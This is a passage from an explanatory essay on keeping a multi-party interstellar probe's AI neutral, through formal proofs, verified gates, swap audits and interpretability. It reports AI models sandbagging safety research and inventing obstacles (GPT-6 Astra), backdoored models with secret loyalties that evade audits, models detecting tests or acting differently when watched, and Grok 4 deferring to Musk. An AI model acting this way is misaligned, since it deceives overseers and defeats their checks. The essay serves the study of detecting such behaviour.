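To avoid relying on such systems, the parties could start again from text that people wrote before language models were common, much as they would build a compiler from a program small enough to read. They would train a modest first model on this text, inspect it, and use it to help prepare the data for the next. They could repeat every training run, and they would have trained every model in the chain themselves. But this would take years, and every model would need the same inspections. The first model might also be too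 weak to help much, so people would have to do most of the writing and grading for the second.

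## What formal proofs can guarantee

Retracing the builds and the training shows where the probe's files came from, but not what the software will do in untested situations, and a probe will meet many of those. *Formal verification* covers every situation. Someone writes down exactly what a program must do, proves mathematically that it does so, and has a computer check the proof. This works well for small programs that people write by hand. Nobody can yet do it for a large neural network, but the parties can put a small verified program between the network and the probe's machinery.

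### A ten-line program and its proof

Suppose a depot divides fuel between ships. If there is enough, every ship gets what it requested. Otherwise, each gets a share proportional to its request, rounded down to a whole unit.

```
1  function divide(fuel, claims):
2      total = 0
3      for (name, request) in claims:
4          total = total + request
5      for (name, request) in claims:
6          if total <= fuel:
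7              grant[name] = request
8          else:
9              grant[name] = round_down(fuel * request / total)
10     return grant
```

If A, B and C request 80, 60 and 60 units and the depot has 100, the program grants 40, 30 and 30.

The *specification* first states what the program may assume: all amounts are whole numbers, none is negative, and no name appears twice. It then states what must be true of the result:

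- No ship gets a negative amount or more than it requested.
- The grants never add up to more than the fuel.
- If there is enough fuel for everyone, every ship gets its full request.

Three ships and amounts below a million already give 10^24 possible inputs, far too many to test. A proof covers them all because it uses letters instead of numbers. Here *F* is the fuel, *T* is the total of the requests and *r* is one ship's request. When fuel is short, *F* is smaller than *T*, so a grant of at most *F* × *r* / *T* can't exceed *r*. The grants add up to at most *F* × *T* / *T*, which is *F*. The program never divides by zero, because it divides only when *T* is greater than *F*, and *F* is at least zero.

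A proof checker needs more detail than this, such as a proof that lines 2 to 4 add up the requests. The author supplies an *invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here the invariant is that after the program has read *k* claims, `total` equals the sum of the first *k* requests. This is true at the start, when both are zero, and each pass adds the same request to both. The checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and it rejects the whole proof if one step doesn't.

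The checker can't verify that the specification is what the parties wanted. Suppose a different program serves A first whenever fuel is short, so that A gets 80 units and B and C get 10 each. No ship gets more than it requested, the grants add up to 100, and the rule for when there is enough fuel doesn't apply. This program also meets the specification, and the checker would accept a proof that it does.

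### Why neutrality takes two runs

The specification doesn't include neutrality, the requirement that swapping the parties' names also swaps how the program treats them. Neutrality is harder to state than the other requirements because, except in a tie, it takes more than one run of the program to show a violation.

Suppose A and B each want 80 of the 100 units of fuel. Under "first come, first served", whoever files first gets 80 and the other gets 20. Under an equal split, each gets 50. Both rules are neutral. Now take a program that serves A first when A files first, but splits the fuel equally when B files first. It favours A, yet each of its runs could also have come from a program that follows one of the neutral rules. An inspector who judges runs one at a time has to either pass this program or fail a neutral one.

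Computer scientists call the record of one run of a program a *trace*. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, and a program has the property if all its traces are in the set. Some requirements can't be expressed this way, and Wayne's *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* gives average response time as an example. One slow response disproves the claim that a server always answers within 10 milliseconds, but not the claim that its average is below 10 milliseconds, because the average also depends on the other responses. Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) introduced the term *hyperproperty* for a requirement on all of a program's traces taken together. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a program satisfies it if the complete set of the program's traces is one of them. Neutrality is a fairly simple hyperproperty, because two traces are always enough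 to expose a violation.

In 1982, the security researchers Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a requirement of this kind called *noninterference*, which means that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group sees. The slides *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions TLA* define it as the requirement that deleting secret commands has no effect on public outputs. At the fuel depot, the names are the secret and the amounts are the output. If changing the names can't change the amounts, the program can't favour anyone by name.

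Computer Things, a newsletter about software, explains that one way to prove this is to run two copies of the program in parallel and compare them. Both copies get the same fuel and requests in the same order, except that A and B are swapped in the second copy's list.

1. Both totals start at zero, and both copies add the same request on each pass, so the totals stay equal.
2. Since the totals and the fuel are equal, both copies take the same branch at line 6.
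3. Lines 7 and 9 calculate the amount from the request, the total and the fuel, so both copies calculate the same amount for each claim.
4. The copies differ only in the name they attach to that amount. B in the second copy gets what A got in the first, and the reverse.

The same argument works for any exchange of names, and it would fail at step 2 or 3 if any line treated the name A differently. It can also expose an innocent mistake. If three ships each request 50 units, they get 33 each and one is left over. A programmer might give the spare unit to the name that comes first in the alphabet. A reviewer could easily miss that this favours A every time, but nobody could complete the proof.

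The proof only covers the amounts. The depot could answer A within a minute and B after a week, and the program would still be neutral according to this specification. To rule this out, the parties would have to add the time of each answer to the list of outputs and prove that it doesn't depend on the names either.

### What it took to verify seL4

The best-known verified program is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the core of an operating system and controls the memory and devices that other programs can use. Its developers proved that its code always follows a full specification of how the kernel should behave. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each verified line of code. The design, programming and proof took about 25 person-years, around half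 of which went into research and tools that later projects could reuse.

Later proofs also cover confidentiality: programs can't learn one another's secrets through the kernel. On some processors the proofs extend to the executable, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The parties to a probe could use a proof of the kernel's executable instead of Wheeler's comparison of two compilers, because a corrupted executable would fail to match the source code. They would have to trust the tools that check the match.

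seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the proofs to hold. Most of the assumptions would give the parties to a probe more work.

| What the proofs assume | What the parties would have to do |
|---|---|
| The processor works as described and nobody has tampered with it | Inspect sample chips and compare chips from different makers |
| A few hundred lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | Read them by hand or extend the proof |
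| No device overwrites the kernel's memory | Verify the software for every device that can write to memory directly |
| Programs don't reveal secrets through timing (for confidentiality only) | Find another method, because the proofs don't cover this |

The developers point out that the proof no longer applies if a cosmic ray changes the memory. This matters much more for a probe that spends decades between the stars than for a computer on Earth. Three processors that vote on every action would catch most such errors if the ray hits only one of them.

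The proof checker could also contain a mistake, but the developers consider this much less likely than a false assumption. They used an existing checker, Isabelle/HOL, in which only a small part of the code needs to be correct. A separate small program can repeat the check, and ten rival parties could each write their own version of that program. They wouldn't have to trust the person who wrote the proof, so this kind of evidence is unusually suitable for people who expect one another to cheat.

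Some verified software has also been tested in practice. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) cites a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

At seL4's original rate, a million lines of software would take about 2,900 person-years to write and verify, or perhaps half that with existing tools. Ammann notes that the effort has tended to grow faster than the size of the system, so the true figure would probably be higher. The code review by ten parties would take about forty person-years. Unless proofs come to require much less work, the parties can verify only a small part of the probe's software.

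### Whether AI makes proofs cheaper

AI systems are well suited to writing proofs because a sound checker rejects any invalid proof, whoever wrote it. The parties could even use an AI they suspect of a hidden loyalty, though it might fail to find a proof.

Ammann directs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to tools that would let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software. Its thesis gives no figure for how much cheaper AI has made verification so far. In its example, which concerns ordinary code, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line piece of biology software that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the claim that AI can make highly secure software practical as a "hypothesis" its funding was meant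 to test. So the parties shouldn't plan a mission around cheap proofs yet, though a probe may be decades away and the cost could fall a lot by then.

Making proofs easier to produce would also leave the specification as the weak point. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully. An AI that helped to write the fuel depot's specification could favour A by leaving out one clause, and every proof would still pass. Each party should therefore have its own people read the specification and try to write unfair programs that satisfy it.

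### How far proofs about neural networks reach

A trained neural network is a program that does a fixed series of calculations, so researchers can try to prove things about it. They compare their tools in an annual competition, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results.

In a typical problem, a network has correctly identified the object in a photograph, and the tool has to prove that the answer stays the same if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. The tool works out a range for each number inside the network. For example, if the network calculates 2*x* − *y*, where *x* and *y* can each be anything from 0 to 1, the result must lie between −1 and 2. The tool passes these ranges from layer to layer until it reaches the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the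 right answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer, the tool has proved that the answer stays the same.

The ranges are often wider than necessary. If two parts of the network both carry *x*, their difference is always 0, but simple ranges only show that it lies between −1 and 1. Better tools track some of these connections. If the ranges are still too wide, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as *x* below 0.5 and *x* above 0.5, and checks each one separately. Each split can double the number of cases, so the computation can quickly become impractical.

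Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the required property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. Some of the problems have practical uses, including a set about 45 networks that compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only 300 neurons and five inputs. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, a single property could take days, whereas the competition allowed under two minutes.

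The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, and most had far fewer. Today's language models use a design called the transformer, which is particularly hard to verify. The competition's dedicated transformer problems used image models with two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. The set's organisers had deliberately kept these models small. Even Gensyn's language model has about 20,000 times as many weights.

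To close this gap, the parties would need a precise statement of what to prove as well as faster computers. One set of problems in the competition deals with text, including questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 weights then classifies the list. The tools verify only the small network, proving that it gives the right answer everywhere inside a box that contains several known rewordings of a sentence. A new rewording might fall outside it. The parties to a probe would have the same difficulty with asteroid disputes, since nobody can draw a box that contains every dispute in which two parties have equally good claims.

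The parties can at least write the neutrality condition in a form that these tools accept. Since the version released in 2026, the competition's format has been able to express properties that involve several runs of the same network. A proof of neutrality is probably feasible for a small network that scores a claim from a few numbers, such as the filing date and the distance to the asteroid. The parties could make the proof easier by having the same network score each claim separately, without its owner's name, although one of the numbers might still reveal the owner.

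The tools are less reliable than seL4's proof checker. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and a new tool had 955, partly because of a late bug. The runner-up, vibecheck, had none in the main track, although two researchers had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Rounding is another source of error, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while real chips round numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

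### A small verified gate around a large model

The parties can avoid verifying the model by limiting what it can do on its own. A small verified program, the *gate*, holds the cryptographic keys and has sole control of the engines, factories, transmitters and weapons. The model makes the difficult judgements but can only send requests to the gate.

To launch a new probe, the model sends the gate a request in a fixed format, with the signed permission that the mandate requires. The gate checks the signatures, confirms that the new probe's software has the agreed hash, and checks that the planned speed is within the mandate's limit. If every check passes, the gate starts the launch. Otherwise it refuses and records the attempt. A verified kernel such as seL4 keeps the model's software from reaching the keys or the engines any other way.

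The computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggests a more ambitious version in the discussion of Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). An untrusted AI would submit a proof with each proposed design or action, and a trusted system would check the proof before accepting the proposal. Proofs are usually much harder to find than to check, so the AI does the harder task and the checker can stay small enough to verify.

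Proofs about the gate don't depend on the model's motives. A proof that the gate never launches a probe without seven valid signatures holds whether the model is loyal to everyone, loyal to the builder or broken. The parties can write the gate's program with the proof in mind, so it doesn't matter that no method can verify every possible program. If the program is about as large as seL4, a few dozen person-years should be enough.

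It is hard to give the gate control of everything that matters. A probe that can copy itself will build mines, factories and vehicles at its destination, and the original proof does not cover machines that have no gate. One participant in the same discussion imagines an AI that sets up its own infrastructure underground or away from Earth and leaves the rest to self-replicating machines. The parties could have the gate allow only factory designs that they have signed. But a factory that can make almost anything can make parts with more than one use, and the gate would have to identify what they are for.

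### Which disloyal acts the gate could stop

A gate can enforce a rule only if it can calculate whether an action breaks the rule, using information that the model can't falsify.

| What the AI does | What the gate could check | Could it stop this? |
|---|---|---|
| Launches a probe without permission | Signatures on the order | Yes |
| Changes the mandate or its own weights | Signatures and the new file's hash | Yes |
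| Gives the builder too much fuel | The ten-line rule | Yes, if the figures are correct |
| Searches a rival's ships more often | Number of searches per party | Partly, with quotas or a lottery |
| Fires on a ship that it falsely calls hostile | The ship's position and identity | Only with sensors that the AI can't influence |
| Ignores a rival's call for help | Time since the call | It could detect the delay but not supply good help |
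| Reports too little ore on a moon that a rival wants | A second measurement | Only with independent instruments |
| Gives colonists advice that suits the builder | Nothing that it can calculate | No |

Even the fuel rule can allocate fuel wrongly if its inputs are wrong. Suppose B requests 60 units, but the AI passes the request on as 20. The program then grants A 50 units instead of 40, B 12 instead of 30, and C 37 instead of 30, even though every proof about the program still holds. Each ship can sign its own request so that the gate can detect any change. A signature can't ensure that the figures for fuel in the tank or ore in a moon are correct, because somebody has to measure those amounts.

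A slanted survey of resources is therefore hard to stop. The gate could randomise the order in which the AI surveys the moons, so the AI can't choose to start with the builder's favourites. But the AI could still study some moons more carefully than others or interpret unclear readings in the builder's favour. Each party could send its own instruments, but this would help only if their readings reached the gate without passing through the AI. The instruments will also break over the centuries, and the AI will probably repair them, which would give it a chance to tamper with them.

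Biased advice is even harder to rule out by proof. A participant in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. A gate could check a message's signature and length, but no formula shows whether the advice is slanted. Slanted advice could lead the colonists to carry out the builder's wishes themselves, with valid signatures.

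For rulings, the gate could compare two runs while the probe is operating. It would send the model each dispute twice, once with the parties swapped, and block the ruling if the two answers didn't match. This check requires repeatable answers. It also fails if the model can infer from other evidence which version is real, as it probably can in a dispute between settlements it has monitored for years.

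### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers hope to prove that the effects of an AI's actions on the world are acceptable, which would cover much more than signatures and fuel. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a system with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The paper argues that developers of sufficiently powerful or risky AI should have to show that it is safe, just as critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards. For a shared probe, this would make the builder responsible for producing the evidence, which seems right because the others can do little after launch.

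ARIA began its programme in 2024 partly to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026 Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on this had become less likely and that AI was advancing faster than expected. The programme now focuses on verification tools and on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. This change is stronger evidence about the politics than about whether a gate would work. The parties to a probe would need agreement only among themselves, and they could refuse to launch without it.

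Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool to show that software on the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail because of certain internal flaws. This didn't show that the rover would land safely or even that the computer's transistors would work. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. He also points out that self-driving cars come with no proof that they won't crash, even though companies have had a strong incentive to produce one.

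A proof about the real world would also need a detailed model and accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson argues that neither is available for the threats people worry about most, because these involve human bodies, minds and societies. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell.

Martinez Suñe replies that guaranteed safe AI doesn't require a failure rate of zero. The specification can set a limit on the probability of harm, and the verifier has to show that the AI stays below it. Omohundro answers that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events, and that engineers can design systems so that their safety is easier to prove. Other participants doubt that anyone can derive useful predictions from those laws without relying on measurements at every stage. Another complaint is that Dickson attacks the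 most extreme proposals. Proving that a piece of DNA could never harm anyone may be hopeless, but proving that a machine won't work without the right password is much more realistic.

The critics accept some of the narrower uses of formal proofs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. For a probe, some of the most valuable uses are narrow, such as protecting the keys, the mandate and the power to launch more probes. A party that got around those protections could take over the whole mission.

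A limit on the probability of harm would be harder to use at another star, even if the parties could agree on one, because it depends on a world model that must be written before any probe has visited. The parties could let the probe improve the model with what it finds, but then the AI would be supplying the description of the world that the gate uses to check its actions.

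## Testing how the model treats each party

No gate can calculate whether a survey was fair or advice was slanted, so the parties have to give the model such work and look at the results. The simplest way is a *black-box audit*, in which inspectors see only the model's inputs and outputs. They describe a situation, record the model's decision, then swap the parties' identities and ask again to see whether the model is neutral.

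### Comparing rulings with the parties exchanged

Suppose inspectors write 200 disputes between the builder (A) and another party (B). In each, one side has a slightly stronger claim. The model rules on every dispute twice, once as written and once with A and B swapped. The inspectors also swap all the other traits that the parties have listed as differences the AI must ignore. Both runs start from the same saved copy of the model, so it can't remember one version while it rules on the other.

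In 170 disputes, the exchange changes the winner, as it should. In the other 30, the same party wins both times: A in 21 and B in nine. All 30 violate neutrality, but models often react to small changes in wording, so the inspectors test whether the violations favour one party. If they don't, each violation is as likely to go to A as to B, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9, in either direction, is 4.3%. This is McNemar's test, and researchers often treat a result below 5% as significant.

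Inspectors who only counted wins would have missed the pattern. A won 212 of the 400 rulings, and 400 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The paired comparison is more sensitive because it sets aside the 170 disputes in which the claims decided the outcome.

A result of 4.3% is still weak evidence if the inspectors run many comparisons. With nine swaps between the builder and the other parties, a model that favours nobody has about a one in three chance of producing at least one split this uneven. The inspectors could divide the 5% threshold by nine, which would require a split of at least 23 to 7, but they would then miss more real favouritism. They would do better to treat 21 to 9 as a lead and write new disputes for that pair. If 1,000 new disputes give the same proportions, 105 to 45, the chance of a split this uneven without favouritism is around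 one in a million.

Some models add randomness to their answers, so inspectors should give them each version of a dispute several times and compare how often A wins. But twenty answers to one dispute only show how the model handles that dispute, so inspectors with a fixed budget usually learn more by testing new ones.

The same method works for tasks without a winner. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, describes how OpenAI used it on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Researchers noticed that when Astra worked on AI safety, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's automatic monitors didn't flag the behaviour. The researchers then gave Astra matched programming tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities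 research. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities research.

The comparison detected something the monitors had missed, but it didn't explain the cause. Marcus Williams of OpenAI thinks Astra may have found the safety tasks dubious but avoided refusing them openly.

### What auditors found in models with a known loyalty

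To test such audits, researchers need test models with a hidden trait they already know about. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger audited three of them, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The models behaved like ordinary assistants unless a conversation met a particular condition. When it did, about 70% of the time they encouraged the user to take extreme, harmful action on behalf of one politician.

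The auditors tried five fixed techniques. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, wrote the beginning of a confession for it to continue, and did the same in what looked like a private notepad. They also removed the assistant role so that the model just continued a text, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They ran ten prompts three times for each technique, so every combination of model, technique and level of knowledge produced 30 answers.

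| Level | What the auditors knew | Most detections for any model and technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 30 |
| 2 | Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the activation condition | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| 5 | The activation condition and the principal | 10 of 30 (33%) |

Knowing the condition but not the principal didn't help the auditors at all. Even at level 5, where they were only trying to confirm what they already knew, most attempts failed.

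Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI auditor that invents scenarios and holds long conversations with the model being tested. Petri audited each model 20 times at each level and never brought out the loyal behaviour at the first three levels. At level 5, people who read the transcripts found the behaviour in eight of the 20 audits for the smallest model, ten for the middle one and eight for the largest.

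The original models had no such loyalty, but the smallest of them looked loyal in 14 of 20 audits, more often than the version that really had the loyalty. The smallest model had apparently only gone along with users who made extreme requests. An auditor without this comparison might have accused an innocent builder. The fixed techniques produced no false detections on the original models, but only because people checked the AI judge's work. Across all the audits, 35 of the judge's 106 alarms were wrong.

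Swapping the principal's name for other names helps to separate a real loyalty from general compliance. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the middle model with four other politicians in place of the principal. The fixed techniques drew out the loyal behaviour in 18% of 50 attempts for the principal and in 4–8% for each of the others. The gap between the principal and the politician at 8% would arise by chance nearly a quarter of the time, but the gap between the principal and all four together would do so a few per cent of the time at most. When Petri was given the principal's identity but not the condition, swapping the names made no meaningful difference, because the loyal behaviour rarely appeared.

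The result also depends on which names inspectors compare. Another test model also responded to several politicians from the same camp as its principal. If inspectors had compared the principal only with those politicians, the loyalty would have looked weaker than it was. The parties should therefore compare the builder with its rivals as well as its allies.

Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of principal and condition, but think this would take too many audits even for moderately long lists. With 50 possible principals, 200 conditions and 20 audits per combination, the search would take 200,000 audits. An interstellar mission could probably run that many, and the list of plausible principals may be short. The conditions are the harder part, because the search fails if the right one isn't among the 200.

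These three models are small by current standards, and their loyalty was narrow. An ordinary swap test with enough disputes would probably detect a probe AI that favoured its builder in every close case. Lamerton and Roger also didn't try audits that examine a model's internal activity, which they think may work better.

### Screening the training data

Lamerton and Roger got better results by looking at the training data. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, read 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and rated how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. In the set where 12.5% of conversations were planted, seven got the top rating, and five of those were planted. At about 6%, three of the five top-rated conversations were planted, and at about 3%, one of three was. They point out that finding a single planted conversation is enough to start an investigation.

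In each of these samples, two harmless conversations, or roughly 2%, also got the top rating. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would cause about 20,000 false alarms. One person could check them in about two months at a minute each, which is manageable for the later stages of training. The monitor also missed many planted conversations. A sample of 100 from the first set should contain about 12, but only five got the top rating.

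A monitor probably wouldn't do this well on a probe's data, because the planted conversations in this experiment encouraged violence and so stood out. A conversation containing a slightly too generous reading of an asteroid claim would look like ordinary legal reasoning. Lamerton and Roger warn that more careful attackers may be able to evade this kind of monitoring entirely. Inspectors could also apply the swap test to the training data, sorting the rulings by the strength of the claims and checking whether A wins more of the close ones than B.

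### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of situations, and inspectors test *n* situations drawn at random. The chance that they see no misbehaviour is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

For 30 tests, the chance of seeing no cases falls to 5% when *p* is 9.5%. If the true rate were higher, the inspectors would probably have seen at least one case. So 0 of 30 gives a 95% upper bound of about 10%, which is far from showing that the behaviour never occurs. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this bound.

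| Tests without a detection | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The tests also have to be independent. Lamerton and Roger's 30 answers came from ten prompts, and repeating a prompt gives less information than trying a new one. For estimating how the model would answer new prompts of the same kind, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 30, and the bound for ten tests is 26%.

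A low upper bound can also be misleading. At the first three levels, the auditors collected 450 answers from each model with the fixed techniques and detected nothing. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.7%, yet each of these models was loyal in about 70% of the conversations that met its condition. Both figures are correct because the bound covers only situations like the ones the auditors tested, and their questions hadn't met the models' conditions.

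This is a serious problem for a mission that may last thousands of years. However many test disputes the inspectors write, they have to guess what people will argue about at a star nobody has visited.

### Models that notice a test

Inspectors can only simulate the most important situations for a probe, in which the AI has arrived at another star, has heard nothing from Earth for decades, and knows that nobody nearby can overrule it. They have to invent the sky, the messages and every instrument reading, and make them all consistent. The AI needs to spot only one mistake to know that it is still on Earth, and a nightwatchman would be far more intelligent than the people who built the simulation.

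Current models are already fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 746 transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were tests. Their score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that models from Chinese developers can also recognise tests.

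Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they had to assume the answers were honest. Their method also can't show whether a model would think about being tested if nobody brought it up. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen studied that in six OpenAI models by comparing a test of whether models respect warnings with similar cases from real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

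All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. This may be because they often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The parties could therefore use such tests to compare two candidate AIs, but not to predict how often either would misbehave at another star.

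Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of one model released in November 2026, expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also looked in the model's internal activity for signs that it was aware of being tested. It found that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published almost nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

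Other evidence on that question is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and its author calls it tentative. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

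Whether a model thinks it is being watched can also affect its behavior. Ray, Srivastava and colleagues asked ten mostly older models to follow a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed the rule more often when told that someone might be monitoring them. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models. A probe's AI at a distant star would have good reason to believe that nobody was watching.

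A positive result from a swap test is stronger evidence than a negative one. The two versions of a dispute look equally artificial, so suspecting a test shouldn't by itself make the model favour A. But a model that does favour A and suspects a test could treat both sides equally until the test is over.

More realistic tests would help, at least for a while. OpenAI replays real conversations with a new model and has another model simulate the responses of the programs the new model uses, but inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation. The parties have no records from another star to replay. They could instead give the probe AI real work in the solar system, such as running a station near Neptune, four light-hours away, and leave it without messages for a year. Its decisions there would have real consequences, so it would be right to take the situation seriously. But the AI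 would also know that people could still reach the station and switch the AI off.

### How users caught Grok 4

Ordinary users have already exposed an apparent loyalty to Elon Musk in a widely used model, Grok 4. Soon after xAI launched it on 9 July 2025, users noticed that it looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. ForkLog reported that the AI researcher Jeremy Howard reproduced this the next day in a fresh chat without special instructions. An Associated Press story carried by Fast Company Middle East described a similar test by Simon Willison. His question didn't mention Musk, but Grok searched for Musk's statements on Israel and Gaza and wrote that his stance "could provide context, given his influence".

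ForkLog thought the behaviour suggested that xAI had tuned the model to consider Musk's views, while Willison (2025) saw a good chance that it was unintended. In a 15 July statement reproduced by Willison, xAI said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, knowing that xAI had made it, searched for what the company or Musk had said and aligned itself with that. xAI changed the model's standing instructions. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), these already described the behaviour as undesired and included a promise to fix the underlying model.

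A simple swap test could have missed this, because Willison's question contained no name to swap. To catch such a preference, inspectors can ask about issues on which the possible principals publicly disagree and count how often the model sides with each. Grok's users could also see its searches. If it had learned Musk's opinions during training, it could have given them without searching, and users would have seen only the answers.

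## Looking inside the model for concealed objectives

People who read a model's ruling normally can't see the calculations behind it, though Grok's users could see its searches. In a *white-box audit*, inspectors have the model's weights and run it on their own machines. They can record every intermediate result and change some of them to see how the ruling changes.

Researchers who look inside a model hope to find traces of a loyalty even while the model behaves perfectly. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied models that deny knowing a secret word or instruction, on the premise that a model can act on a secret only if it represents the secret internally. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* makes the same argument for loyalties: a model loyal to A must represent A separately from other actors and give A's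 interests a special status. Kwon and colleagues caution that a narrow loyalty may work more like a reflex and leave a fainter trace.

### What inspectors can measure

A language model passes each word of a text through a stack of *layers*. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for the word, called its *activation*. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each list. The activations depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same once training ends.

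A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself, so researchers look for *directions*, which are patterns across the whole list. Suppose the list had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 1) in disputes that involve A and (1, 3) in disputes that involve B. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, −2), the direction that points from B to A. To classify a new activation, inspectors multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and add the results. The point halfway between the averages, (3, 2), gives 4 × 3 − 2 × 2 = 8, so they count anything above 8 as A. An activation of (4, 2) gives 12, which suggests a dispute that involves A.

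Such a classifier is usually called a *linear probe*, a term unrelated to spacecraft. Four of the ten linear classifiers in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) use this kind of subtraction. The other six learned their directions from labelled examples, which often works better when the averages alone don't separate the two groups well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) names logistic regression, a standard statistical method, as a common way to learn such directions.

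A classifier can be very accurate and still reveal little about the model's decisions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that the model may not use the information that a classifier extracts. A probe AI that has just read a ship's name will have some trace of the owner in its activations, even if the owner doesn't affect its ruling.

Inspectors also have to decide in advance what a linear classifier should look for. A *sparse autoencoder* avoids this. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train to rebuild each activation from a long menu of directions, called *features*, using only a few at a time:

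activation ≈ *f*₁ × *d*₁ + *f*₂ × *d*₂ + *f*₃ × *d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction, and each *f* is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any given word. People or another AI read the passages in which a feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "shipping law". The rebuilt activation never matches the original exactly, so a loyalty could be encoded in the part that no feature explains. Linear classifiers partly address this problem because they work on the complete activation.

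### From a general question to a finding

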